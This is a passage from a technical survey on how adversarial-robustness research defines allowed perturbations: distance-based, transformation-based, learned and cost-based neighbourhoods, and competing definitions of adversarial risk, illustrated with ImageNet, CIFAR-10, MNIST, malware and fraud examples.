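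The second variant uses a hierarchy of classes to multiply g by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more closely related classes. With a weight of 0.25, a perturbation can go only an eighth of the way towards an image of a related class, instead of halfway. The neighbourhood of an English foxhound extends less far towards Irish wolfhounds than towards fire engines. A classifier that confuses two breeds under attack therefore loses less robust accuracy than one that confuses a dog with a vehicle. This suits nested tasks, where some mistakes matter less than others.

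### Tests on ImageNet

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 corruptions (30 kinds, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each) to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated all of these as label-preserving, and used the differences between whole photographs of different classes as label-changing perturbations. A good measure should give low values to the corruptions and high values to the differences between classes.

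L_infinity distance could not separate corruptions from swaps, because many corruptions change at least one pixel almost as much as swapping the photograph does. Projected displacement and DreamSim each allowed a limit that excluded the swaps and included most corruptions. The table gives values for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at its strongest tested setting. The limits in the last row are about half the average value for a swap.

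| Change | L_infinity | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-changing perturbation | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightening | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Limit used in the comparison | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Projected displacement handles noise better than DreamSim here, but it puts brightening above the limit, probably because adding brightness everywhere moves a picture towards every brighter photograph in the training set. Muthukumar's group argues that severe weather and digital corruptions remove most of the information in an image. That may be true of heavy fog, but it explains brightening less well, since DreamSim treats brightening as a small change. Overall the two measures perform about equally well, and projected displacement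 needs no pretrained network or similarity judgements. This could make it valuable for tasks where even experts find it hard to say how similar two inputs are.

The test of label-changing perturbations was easy, however. Replacing a whole photograph is about as large as a label change can be, and by construction, moving all the way to a sampled training image has a threat of at least 2. The evidence against L_p distance came from much smaller label changes. If D is the L_2 distance from the original to the nearest sampled image of another class, the formula implies

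threat(x, δ) ≤ 2 · ‖δ‖ / D

In Tramèr's example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L_2 distance of 19, so the threat of that change is below 1 whenever D is more than 38. The label changes in Gaziv's experiment had a length of 30, so their threat is below 1 whenever D is more than 60. Two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. The nearest of almost 50,000 sampled images will be closer than that, but the practical measure probably still permits many label changes of this kind.

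Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six classifiers from RobustBench. They attacked each with L_infinity changes of up to 16/255, then moved the altered images into the projected displacement neighbourhood. Robust accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.32 for the best classifier, ConvNeXt-L, and from 0.04 to 0.17 for XCiT-L12. Using masks or the class hierarchy made almost no further difference. They take the increases as a sign that the measure removes unsafe changes.

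Shrinking a neighbourhood can never lower true robust accuracy, whichever changes it removes. The size of the reported increase is also hard to interpret, because the definition uses 16/255, or about 0.063, as the limit on both projected displacement and L_infinity distance. The paper's theorem suggests a limit of 1 for projected displacement. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L_infinity change of 16/255 has an L_2 length of at most 24.3, so its threat is below 1 unless a sampled image of another class is within an L_2 distance of about 49. A limit of 1 would therefore have excluded few of these attacks, if any, and the reported increase comes mostly from removing changes that count as safe at that limit. The attacks were also not adapted to the smaller neighbourhood, and the researchers acknowledge that adapted attacks would often give a lower, more accurate figure for robust accuracy.

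### Budgets and cells that follow the data

A simpler design keeps the L_p ball but gives each input its own budget. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, set the budget for a training input x to

c · (distance from x to the nearest training input with a different label)

If c is at most 1/2, the balls around differently labelled inputs can't overlap, so no point is given two different labels in training.

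One of their examples has two pairs of points in a plane, and the points in each pair belong to different classes. The left pair is at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and the right pair is at heights 0.9 and 2. The left pair limits a fixed budget to 0.1. A classifier with its boundary at height 1 everywhere meets that budget, but the boundary is needlessly close to the lower point on the right. With c = 1/2, each budget is half the distance between the points in the pair, which is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The boundary then has to pass halfway between the points on both sides.

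Chowdhury and Urner also show that a small change in a fixed budget can have a large effect. They compare the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs, with the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy. If at most 2% of inputs are within the budget's distance of the Bayes-optimal classifier's decision boundary, requiring robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But for some data, a budget only slightly above the range where this holds makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

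Their ideal version, the adaptive robust loss, requires a classifier to be correct on x and to give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x on which a reference Bayes-optimal classifier's answer is constant. Nobody has that classifier, so they use the nearest differently labelled training input instead. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow when random points from these balls are added to the training data, with c = 1/2, provided each input has one definite label. The number of training inputs required includes a factor of 3^d, where d is the number of coordinates. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that factor alone is about 10^374, so the theorem shows consistency but gives no practical guarantee.

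Measurements on real images suggest that c = 1/2 is too large. At that value, the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured would give every MNIST digit an L_infinity budget of at least 0.368 and every CIFAR-10 photograph a budget of at least 0.106. The human studies by Tramèr's and Sharif's groups found that smaller changes can alter the label people give. A smaller c would reduce the problem, but the training labels don't determine how small it should be.

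Balls are also an inconvenient shape for covering the region where a classifier has to be right. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, assume that the natural images of each class lie on a thin surface in the much larger space of pixel values. The classifier has to be right everywhere within some distance of that surface, including between the training images. They replace each ball with a Voronoi cell, the set of inputs nearer to one training image than to any other. When training images are dense, these cells are long in the directions that lead away from the surface, and many attacks move inputs in those directions.

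Suppose two classes lie on parallel lines that are 2 apart, and the classifier has to be right within 0.5 of each line. The balls around the training points can have a radius of at most 1, so they cover the required strip only if every point on a line is within √(1² − 0.5²), or 0.87, of a training point. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose answer is constant in each Voronoi cell, it is enough that every point on a line is within √(1.5² − 0.5²), or 1.41, of a training point. This is because an input in the strip is at least 1.5 from the other line.

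The advantage grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. For flat parallel surfaces of k dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the balls need on the order of 2^(k/2) times as many training points, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20. The proof assumes that ball-based training guarantees nothing outside the balls, but a real network may generalise beyond them. In experiments, they report that their method, which does not require choosing a budget, improved significantly on the best earlier results on MNIST and was competitive on CIFAR-10.

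The practical form of projected displacement with a limit of 1 is nearly the same design. Its neighbourhood is also a Voronoi cell, but one defined by comparing x only with a sample of images from other classes, so images of the same class don't restrict it. Both designs assume that an input has the label of the nearest known image in L_2 distance, which the green 3 and the one-pixel task contradict.

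In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ask what classifier non-parametric methods should approach as the training set grows. Their target is a classifier that is as robust as possible without losing any ordinary accuracy. It gives the Bayes-optimal label wherever data occur, and it labels every other point by copying the nearest place where they do. They call a learning method neighbourhood consistent if the share of inputs it classifies correctly throughout their neighbourhoods approaches the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier. For technical reasons, they first shrink the neighbourhoods by a factor κ that can be arbitrarily close to 1.

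This removes the error caused by having too few training images, but not the assumption about empty regions. If natural images never include anything between a clear 3 and a clear 5, even unlimited data can't show where people would stop seeing a 3. The target classifier puts the boundary halfway between them, as measured by the chosen distance, but people may put it somewhere else.

### Removing the changes that alter the label

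Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep a fixed budget but count only label-preserving changes against the classifier. They compare a classifier f with a base classifier g, which for images is human vision. A perturbation δ is adversarial only if

- its size is at most ε
- f and g agree on the original, so f(x) = g(x)
- g gives the altered input the same label, so g(x + δ) = g(x)
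- f gives it a different one.

This resolves the earlier case of a handwritten 3 that was closer to a 5 than to a shifted copy of itself. The budget can now be large enough to include the shifted 3, because the third condition removes the 5. The neighbourhood is a ball with the label-changing inputs cut out, so it doesn't have to be convex. With a large enough budget, it can contain the shifted stripes without the grey image between them.

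Suggala and colleagues prove that this removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They define adversarial risk as the share of inputs for which an adversarial perturbation exists, and consider a classifier that minimises

ordinary error + λ · adversarial risk

If g is Bayes-optimal, every minimiser is Bayes-optimal too, whatever the weight λ. Without the third condition, the proof needs a much stronger assumption, that practically no input is within ε of a class boundary. If g is not Bayes-optimal, a large λ pulls the classifier towards g and away from the most accurate one. The theorem also allows f to be any function and assumes the data distribution is known, so it doesn't show whether training a real network can produce such a classifier.

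The definition removes the incentive to make invariance errors but doesn't measure them. It no longer penalises a classifier for reading the 5 correctly, yet a classifier that still reads the 5 as a 3 also goes unpenalised, because the 5 is now outside the neighbourhood where answers are checked. That mistake counts towards the ordinary error only if similar 5s occur in the data.

The definition also requires g(x + δ) for every altered input an attack considers. That is impractical if g is a person, so the definition is most useful for tasks with an automatic but slow oracle, such as the sandbox for malicious PDF files.

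### How much each design has to know

In the one-pixel task, if the original value is 0.1 and the only other training value is 0.9, a sound and complete neighbourhood would extend up to 0.3.

| Design | What it has to know | Neighbourhood extends up to |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projected displacement | Correct label of every input | 0.3 |
| Base classifier, with a budget of 0.4 | Correct label of every altered input within the budget | 0.3 |
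| Practical projected displacement | Labels of the training images | 0.5 |
| Input-dependent budget, c = 1/2 | Labels of the training images | 0.5 |
| Voronoi cell | Position of the training images, and the label of the original | 0.5 |

Tramèr's lemma about aligned distances doesn't apply directly to exact projected displacement, which is sound but not aligned. But the first two designs have the right boundary only because someone supplies it. The other three assume much less about the task, and put the boundary halfway between the training images regardless of how the oracle labels that point.

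More training data changes the error without removing it. If the dataset also contained a bright pixel at 0.35, the last three neighbourhoods would end at 0.225, which is sound but leaves out some dark pixels. With a training image at every bright value, they would end at 0.2, halfway to the true boundary. The factor of 1/2 therefore makes neighbourhoods too large when the dataset lacks images near the boundary and too small when it has many.

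Ordinary datasets contain few images near a boundary. Altered images that people have relabelled, such as the hand-edited digits in Sharif's and Tramèr's experiments, lie much closer. Adding them to the training images would shrink these neighbourhoods where they are unsound, and people would need to label only a selection of altered images, not every one that an attack tries.

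## Neighbourhoods defined by transformations and by the attacker's costs

A developer who knows that certain transformations preserve an image's label can define the neighbourhood as every image those transformations produce from the original. Nobody then has to label the altered images or measure their distance from the original.

### Rotating, recolouring and moving brightness

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Three numbers describe each altered image: the angle θ and the two shifts a and b. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

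(u · cos θ − v · sin θ + a, u · sin θ + v · cos θ + b)

A 30-degree rotation without a shift moves a pixel from (10, 0) to about (8.7, 5).

The attacker chooses only three numbers, so an evaluator can try a grid that spans the whole neighbourhood. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled every combination correctly. The table shows this accuracy for different kinds of training. In "worst of ten" training, the program tried ten random combinations on each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss.

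| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, tested on unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| L_infinity adversarial training | 1.2% | 6.0% | not given |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

Trying combinations was also a much harder test than following gradients, the usual way to attack within an L_p ball. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-based search left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, ten random tries left it with 20.1%, and the grid search left it with 2.8%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a search that only moves uphill gets stuck. The grid skips the angles between its points, so its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

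Whether this neighbourhood is sound depends on the task. Rotating an image of a van by 30 degrees is harmless, but the same rotation is a problem if the classifier has to tell a handwritten × from a +. The strokes of an × are 45 degrees from vertical and horizontal. After the rotation they are only 15 degrees away, and most people would probably read the symbol as a +.

More recent networks still react to much smaller shifts. The most accurate model in *Lost in Translation* (2024) was DINOv2, a large network that learned from images without labels, and it scored below 63% when an attacker could shift the image by one pixel. The paper also tested a method that is mathematically guaranteed to be robust to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one, but it too was far from robust to one-pixel shifts. The guarantee doesn't cover the movement of a real camera,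 which brings new scenery into the picture at the edge.

For colours, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, require the attacker to use a single function f for every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) becomes (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Recolouring applies the same function f to every pixel's colour, so two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. Edges and shading therefore survive a change that would ruin the picture if each pixel changed separately. Laidlaw and Feizi limit how far f can move any colour, and require it to move similar colours in similar ways. If it lightens green, it has to lighten yellow-green as well. Their attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%. However, their program enforced the first limit exactly but only penalised uneven changes, so some of its images may lie outside the set they define. Recolouring is also unsound for tasks that depend on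 colour, such as judging whether a tomato is ripe.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness as material that an attacker can move from one pixel to another. This set does use a distance, but one chosen so that shifts, rotations and distortions count as small. After scaling both images so that their brightness adds up to 1, the Wasserstein distance between x and x′ is

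min over plans Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Πᵢⱼ is the amount that a plan moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit from i to j. The plan must use up all the brightness in x and produce exactly x′. If the cost is the distance in pixels, turning the striped row (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) into (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) costs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Shifting fine stripes by one pixel costs 1 however wide the picture is, whereas under L_p distance the shifted picture was as far away as any picture can be.

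The neighbourhood in the experiments was still too small to include that shift. Its budget of 0.1 allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel, so it also excludes a white digit on a black background that has moved by one pixel. It excludes any overall darkening too, because total brightness has to stay the same. Sen and colleagues also found that this measure, the earth mover's distance, is a poor guide to what people notice.

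At that budget, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, and adversarial training raised it to 76%. The 76% is probably too high. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) found that the attack's projection step pulled images too close to the original, which left part of the budget unused. In a test where the right answer was at a distance of 0.5, the step returned points at 0.27 to 0.44. With an exact projection and a budget of only 0.005, they reduced another CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, while the older attack left it at 65.6%. A neighbourhood that suits the task better can therefore give a less reliable robustness figure if it is harder to search.

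### Learning the set from pairs of images

Nobody has a formula for how a room looks when someone moves the lamp, but it is easy to photograph the same room under several lamps. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generative network g on such pairs. It takes an original image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and produces an altered image. The neighbourhood is everything it can produce from codes of limited length:

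N(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The attacker changes only the code and must stay within an L_2 ball. This keeps the practical advantages of L_2 distance, including easy projection and randomized smoothing, even though the altered images can be far from the original in pixel values.

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which trains three networks together. An encoder takes an original image and its altered version and outputs a distribution over codes. A generator reconstructs the altered image from the original and a code drawn from that distribution. A third network predicts a distribution over codes from the original alone, and training penalises differences between this distribution and the encoder's. The penalty is needed because an attacker starts with only the original.

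They then ask whether the neighbourhood contains a close copy of each altered image in the data, a condition they call the necessary subset property. Their Theorem 1 gives a bound. If the generator rebuilds an altered image with an average squared error of e over the encoder's codes, some code within the budget rebuilds it with a squared error of at most

e / (1 − α)

α is the share of a bell-shaped distribution of codes that lies outside a chosen radius. With e = 0.02 and α = 5%, the bound is about 0.021. A smaller α tightens the bound but requires a larger budget. Any remaining difference between the two ranges of codes also requires a larger budget. A second theorem shows that training also makes the observed changes likely when someone picks a code at random, which is useful for data augmentation.

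These guarantees concern completeness, and only for changes like those in the data. They don't ensure that the other images in the neighbourhood keep their label. A neighbourhood that contained every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property with no error. Soundness depends on how people collected the pairs. Two photographs of the same room show the same furniture, so every pair keeps its label, but the generator also blends and extends its training examples, and it could blur a chair into a stool. Wong and Kolter used their sets to train networks that are certifiably robust to changes in lighting. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and real lighting may produce others.

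### Several kinds of change at once

A real photograph can be both rotated and badly lit, so a developer may want a classifier to resist several kinds of change. The developer can combine the sets of allowed changes either by limiting the attacker to one kind per image or by letting the attacker apply several kinds one after another.

Laidlaw and Feizi prove that applying two kinds of change one after the other can produce images that neither kind can produce alone. Suppose an attacker can multiply an image's brightness by any factor from 0.6 to 1.4 and can also change each pixel by up to 0.1. Brightening can turn a two-pixel image of (0.5, 0.5) into (0.7, 0.7), and individual changes can then turn that into (0.8, 0.6). The attacker needs both, because brightening keeps equal pixels equal and individual changes can raise a 0.5 pixel only to 0.6. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, combining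 recolouring with other attacks reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.6%.

Combining sound sets in this way can give an unsound one. In the earlier one-pixel task, a pixel is "bright" if its value is at least 0.3. A pixel with value 0.2 stays "dark" if it is multiplied by 1.4, which gives 0.28, or if 0.05 is added, which gives 0.25. Multiplying and then adding gives 0.33, which is bright.

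If the attacker has to choose one kind of change, the combined neighbourhood is the union of the individual sets, and it is sound whenever each set is. Training may still be difficult. Tramèr and Boneh studied robustness to several L_p perturbations at once in 2019. Two kinds of change can conflict. Suppose an input has two features, both equal to 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and one attacker can change the first feature while another can change the second. A classifier can resist either attacker alone by using only the feature that attacker can't change. But if an attacker can choose which feature to change, the input (1, −1) could have come from either class, so no classifier can have robust accuracy above 50%.

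But the oracle has to give (1, −1) a single label, so one of the two changes that lead to it must have altered the correct label, which means that at least one of the sets was unsound. If every set is sound, the oracle's label stays the same throughout all of them, and the oracle has perfect robust accuracy on the combination. The task therefore allows robustness to all of them, so when sound sets conflict in practice, the cause must be the training method or the network.

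Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, analyse such a conflict between L_p and colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss grows as each pixel value increases. For very small changes, the damage an L_p attacker can do is proportional to the length of g, measured in a suitable norm. An attacker who can only change colours can exploit only the part of g that points along colour directions, so a classifier resists colour changes completely if that part is zero. The analysis makes three assumptions:

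- The loss is smooth enough for the gradient to describe small changes.
- The classifier has to stay sensitive to some direction u that the task depends on, so the product ⟨g, u⟩ must be at least C.
- The direction u lies partly, but not entirely, along colour directions.

Suppose there are two directions, the first of which is a colour direction, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and C = 1. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the classifier must also ignore colour, the first entry has to be 0, and the shortest gradient is (0, 1.25). Ignoring colour therefore makes the classifier 25% more sensitive to L_2 changes.

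This is a drawback, but it doesn't make robustness to both changes impossible. The proof also covers only very small changes and values of p strictly between 1 and infinity, although the experiments use L_infinity attacks. The experiments still show a strong conflict for some methods. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each method trained the network on several attacks at once. The ACE attack changes colours.

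| Method | Unaltered | L_infinity attack, 8/255 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% |

Xie and colleagues' method, TaFD, uses the frequencies in an image to predict which kind of attack it has undergone, then sends the image to a part of the network specialised for that kind. On another network, MobileViT-XS, TaFD had the highest accuracy of all nine methods against both attacks, at 22.4% and 21.6%. This suggests that robustness to one does not always come at the expense of the other.

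These are the designers' own results, and they have two weaknesses as measures of combined robustness. Xie and colleagues average accuracy over the attacks, but an attacker would choose whichever works best on each image, which could make accuracy much lower. They also acknowledge that some of the colour attacks have no explicit limit, so it is hard to say which neighbourhood the figures apply to.

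### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

Robustness to one set of changes often carries over poorly to another. L_infinity adversarial training left the MNIST network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts than standard training did. Laidlaw and Feizi reduced a classifier trained with TRADES, another defence against L_p changes, to 5.7% accuracy. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by the US National Science Foundation's safe-learning researchers, describes common threat models as "narrow and artificial" and calls for robustness to threats absent from a system's training.

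Researchers can test whether a defence generalises to new attacks by keeping some attacks out of training, as Laidlaw's group did when they tested perceptual adversarial training. But researchers can only hold back attacks they already know about, so success on those attacks doesn't bound the damage an unknown one could do.

The theorem by Döttling and colleagues shows how much larger a model may have to be if the developer doesn't know the measure in advance. In the two-feature example, a third feature would have solved the problem, because a majority vote survives any single change. Their simplified task with three encryptions works in the same way, except that a small model can store only one key and so can't take the vote. The full theorem uses n encrypted features and defines the distance as a weighted count of the features that differ:

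dist(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ}

The attacker has to keep the distance below 1, so they cannot change a feature that has a weight of 1, but they can change all the features that have a weight of 1/n.

The attacker first finds out which keys the model has stored. For each feature, the attacker replaces the encryption with one of the opposite class in many inputs and checks whether the classifier's accuracy changes. If it does, the model must have stored that feature's key. The attacker then picks a dissimilarity measure that leaves unprotected exactly the features whose keys the model has stored, and replaces them all.

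With 10,000 features, keys of 10¹⁰ bits and an attacker who can replace a quarter of the features, a model that knows the measure in advance needs a single key. Without that knowledge, the attacker can fool any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than about 2,500 keys, or 2.5 × 10¹³ bits. (The paper's own figure for this example is ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetical slip.)

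The theorem also requires that the attacker can query the model and choose the measure after training, and it relies on standard assumptions that certain codes are hard to break. The task is artificial, but the result shows that a developer can't always put off choosing a measure by training one compact model to resist them all.

### What the attacker needs to achieve

All these neighbourhoods are defined by changes that people would consider harmless. Gilmer and colleagues start instead from what an attacker is trying to do, and distinguish five constraints.

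| Constraint | Does the attacker start from a given original? | What the altered input has to satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | People can't tell it from the original | None found by 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | It keeps the original's content | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | No | It seems real to a person | Voice command hidden in an advertisement |
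| Content-constrained input | No | It carries certain content | Spam, malicious software |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The boxing match shows that resemblance can be the wrong criterion, because its viewers want the copyright check to fail and so are on the attacker's side. The same constraint applies when someone posts compromising pictures to harass a person, except that the people who see them are neutral. In both cases, an L_p budget would exclude most of what the attacker would do.

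The altered input doesn't need to be close to any original, even when someone who might become suspicious is present. Suppose an attacker wants a voice assistant to unlock a door without alarming anyone in the room. The people there have no clean recording to compare the sound with. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether a subtly altered recording or a brief, unintelligible noise sounds less suspicious depends on the surroundings.

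The last three constraints in the table have no original x, so there is no neighbourhood N(x) and robust accuracy has no clear meaning. The attacker can look for a failure anywhere among the permitted inputs. If each spam message independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past a filter, a spammer who tries 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An improvement in accuracy around randomly chosen messages would not reveal this risk.

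It also matters whether attackers commit to a method before or after the developer trains the classifier. If they have to commit first, the developer can collect examples and train on them. If the classifier comes first, it has to withstand whatever attackers choose afterwards, as in Döttling's theorem. Spam filtering alternates between these two cases because both sides keep adapting.

### Prices in place of distances

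Many classifiers take table rows as input, with columns such as account age, purchase amount and email address. L_2 distance makes little sense for such data because it depends on the units. If account age is in days and purchase amount is in dollars, a change of 365 days outweighs a change of 300 dollars, but the order reverses if age is in years. L_0 distance doesn't depend on the units, but it treats a new email address and a ten-year-old account as equally easy to obtain.

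In the weighted count in Döttling's theorem, each weight can be the price an attacker pays to change that feature. Suppose a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to a criminal, and that it costs $1 to get a new email address, $15 to arrange another delivery address and $30 to buy an old account. The neighbourhood contains every record that the criminal can produce for less than $20. It includes a change to both addresses, which costs $16, but not a change of account. The criminal can easily make a profit by evading a detector that relies on the email address, but not one that relies on the account's age. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it looks at features that are expensive to change.

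The budget then comes from the attacker's expected gain, so nobody has to choose it by looking at pictures. The gain can vary with the altered record. Typing a smaller purchase amount costs nothing, but reducing a purchase from $200 to $50 gives up $150 of goods. An attack is worthwhile only if

value of the altered record if it succeeds − cost of producing it > 0

How hard it is for an attacker to change a feature can also depend on the direction of the change. An attacker can easily replace an old account with a new one, but would have to wait ten years for the new account to become ten years old.

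The prices are hard to find out, differ between attackers and change over time. If old accounts become cheap after the developer has trained the detector, the neighbourhood grows. A developer who is unsure of the prices can compare the detector's performance under several price lists, though a model that resists one list may fail under another, according to Döttling's theorem.

### Programs that must run and texts that must keep their meaning

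A malware writer can use any program that still does its job, but Gilmer and colleagues found two proposed defences that assume the attacker changes only a few of the detector's input features. In practice, malware writers have long used viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it, which can change many features at once.

A limit on feature changes can also allow changes that would stop the malware from working. Suppose a program sends stolen passwords to its author, and one feature records whether it contacts the internet. Switching that feature off changes only one entry, but the resulting list may not correspond to any program that can still send the passwords. A neighbourhood for malware should therefore consist of programs that keep the original's function, rather than feature lists. A sandbox can check whether a program keeps that function, as it did for malicious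 PDF files.

Text has no equivalent of a sandbox for checking whether an edited sentence keeps its meaning. Counting changed words is a poor substitute. Changing "the plot was good" to "the plot was not good" adds only one word but reverses the opinion, while changing it to "the story was enjoyable" replaces two words and keeps the opinion. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest a text version of their recolouring attack, in which the attacker replaces a word with a synonym throughout a document. But whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Inexpensive" can replace "cheap" in a review of a train ticket, but not in "a cheap joke", where "cheap" means in poor taste.

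People therefore have to check the altered texts, and what they should judge depends on the attack. If the attack targets a classifier of film reviews, they should judge whether the review is still favourable, which is a narrower question than whether the two texts mean the same thing. For spam, they should judge whether the message still advertises the product, even if its grammar is clumsy. If the message has to pass as genuine, they should also judge whether it sounds natural.

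People have to check the texts that an attack finds, as well as the replacement rule in general. Even if they approve 95% of a program's synonyms in random sentences, they may approve fewer of those in the attack's texts. An attack tries many replacements and keeps those that change the classifier's answer, and a replacement that changes the meaning is more likely to do that. If an attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 reviews, but people find that 25 of those 60 now express a different opinion, only 35 are sensitivity errors. In the other 25, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

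### When cost settles the question

Cost alone can define the neighbourhood when the label records a fact that the attacker's changes can't affect. A purchase with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the criminal types into the form, so every record the criminal can afford to produce keeps the label "fraud", and nobody has to judge whether two records look alike. But if the criminal can afford to copy an honest customer's record exactly, no classifier can label both records correctly, and the developer's only options are to collect other information or make copying more expensive.

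In the boxing and malware examples, the attacker needs the label to stay the same, because people will not watch a match they cannot recognise and malware cannot steal anything if it no longer runs. Someone still has to check that each altered input keeps its label, but the attacker has no reason to change the label. A viewer or a sandbox can therefore do this check in place of a distance measure.

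The attacker who covers a stop sign with another sign has no such reason to preserve the label, and low cost doesn't show that the sign still means "stop". Similarly, a loan applicant can lower the debt shown on an application by lying about it or by paying it off, and either may be worth it to the applicant. Lying doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay the loan, so the lender's classifier should keep its answer. But paying off the debt may make the applicant a safer borrower, in which case the correct label may have changed. The two applications can be identical, so the lender has to check the debt itself to tell them apart.

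## Robustness judged by the correct label, without a distance

If a viewer or a sandbox can check each altered input, nobody has to assume that it keeps the original's label. Robustness can then mean that the classifier is right about the altered input itself. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare this definition with two more common ones. For a classifier f, an oracle O and an original x, an altered input x′ within the budget is a successful attack under

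- the prediction-change definition if f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- the corrupted-instance definition if f(x′) ≠ O(x)
- the error-region definition if f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy follows the corrupted-instance definition, since it uses only the original input's label.

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about every original and no change within the budget alters the correct label. Otherwise they can disagree, even when the input is a single pixel. In the earlier one-pixel task, a pixel is "bright" if its value is at least 0.3. Suppose the original has a value of 0.25, which is dark, and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.15 to 0.35. The table shows whether a successful attack exists.

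| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to "bright" at 0.3, like the oracle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always answers "dark" | No | No | Yes |
| Always answers "bright" | No | Yes | Yes |

The error-region definition is the only one under which the perfect classifier passes and both of the others fail. For example, the classifier that always answers "dark" makes an invariance error at 0.32, which is not counted under the other two definitions or Suggala's.

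### A rule with too many conditions

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the definitions can differ on an artificial task. Each input is a list of 100 random bits, and the correct label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise, a rule called a monotone conjunction. The learner has to find out which bits matter. The distance between two inputs is the number of bits that differ.

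Suppose the true rule depends on 20 bits. About one random input in a million satisfies it, so a training set of 7,232 inputs will almost certainly contain no "yes" examples. A standard algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit only when a "yes" example has a 0 in that position. Without any "yes" examples, it drops no bits, but the resulting rule is still wrong on only about one random input in a million.

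A typical input has 50 zeros, ten of them among the 20 bits that matter. An attacker has to flip all 50 to make the learned rule output "yes", so the average distance to the nearest successful attack is about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But flipping only the ten zeros that matter changes the correct label to "yes", while the learned rule still outputs "no" because the other 40 bits are still zeros. The average distance under the error-region definition is therefore about 10.

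For a learned rule with h bits and a different true rule with c bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average distance is

- h/2 + 2^(−h) for prediction change
- between h/4 and h + 1/2 for corrupted instance
- between min(h, c)/16 and 1 + min(h, c) for error region.

The experiments used true rules of 30 sizes, with 500 runs for each size. With FIND-S, the three robustness values diverged as the theorems predict. A second algorithm, which never uses more than eight bits, gave three similar values when the true rule was long, because its own rule was then shorter. The usual definitions therefore overstate robustness most when the classifier requires conditions that the true rule does not.

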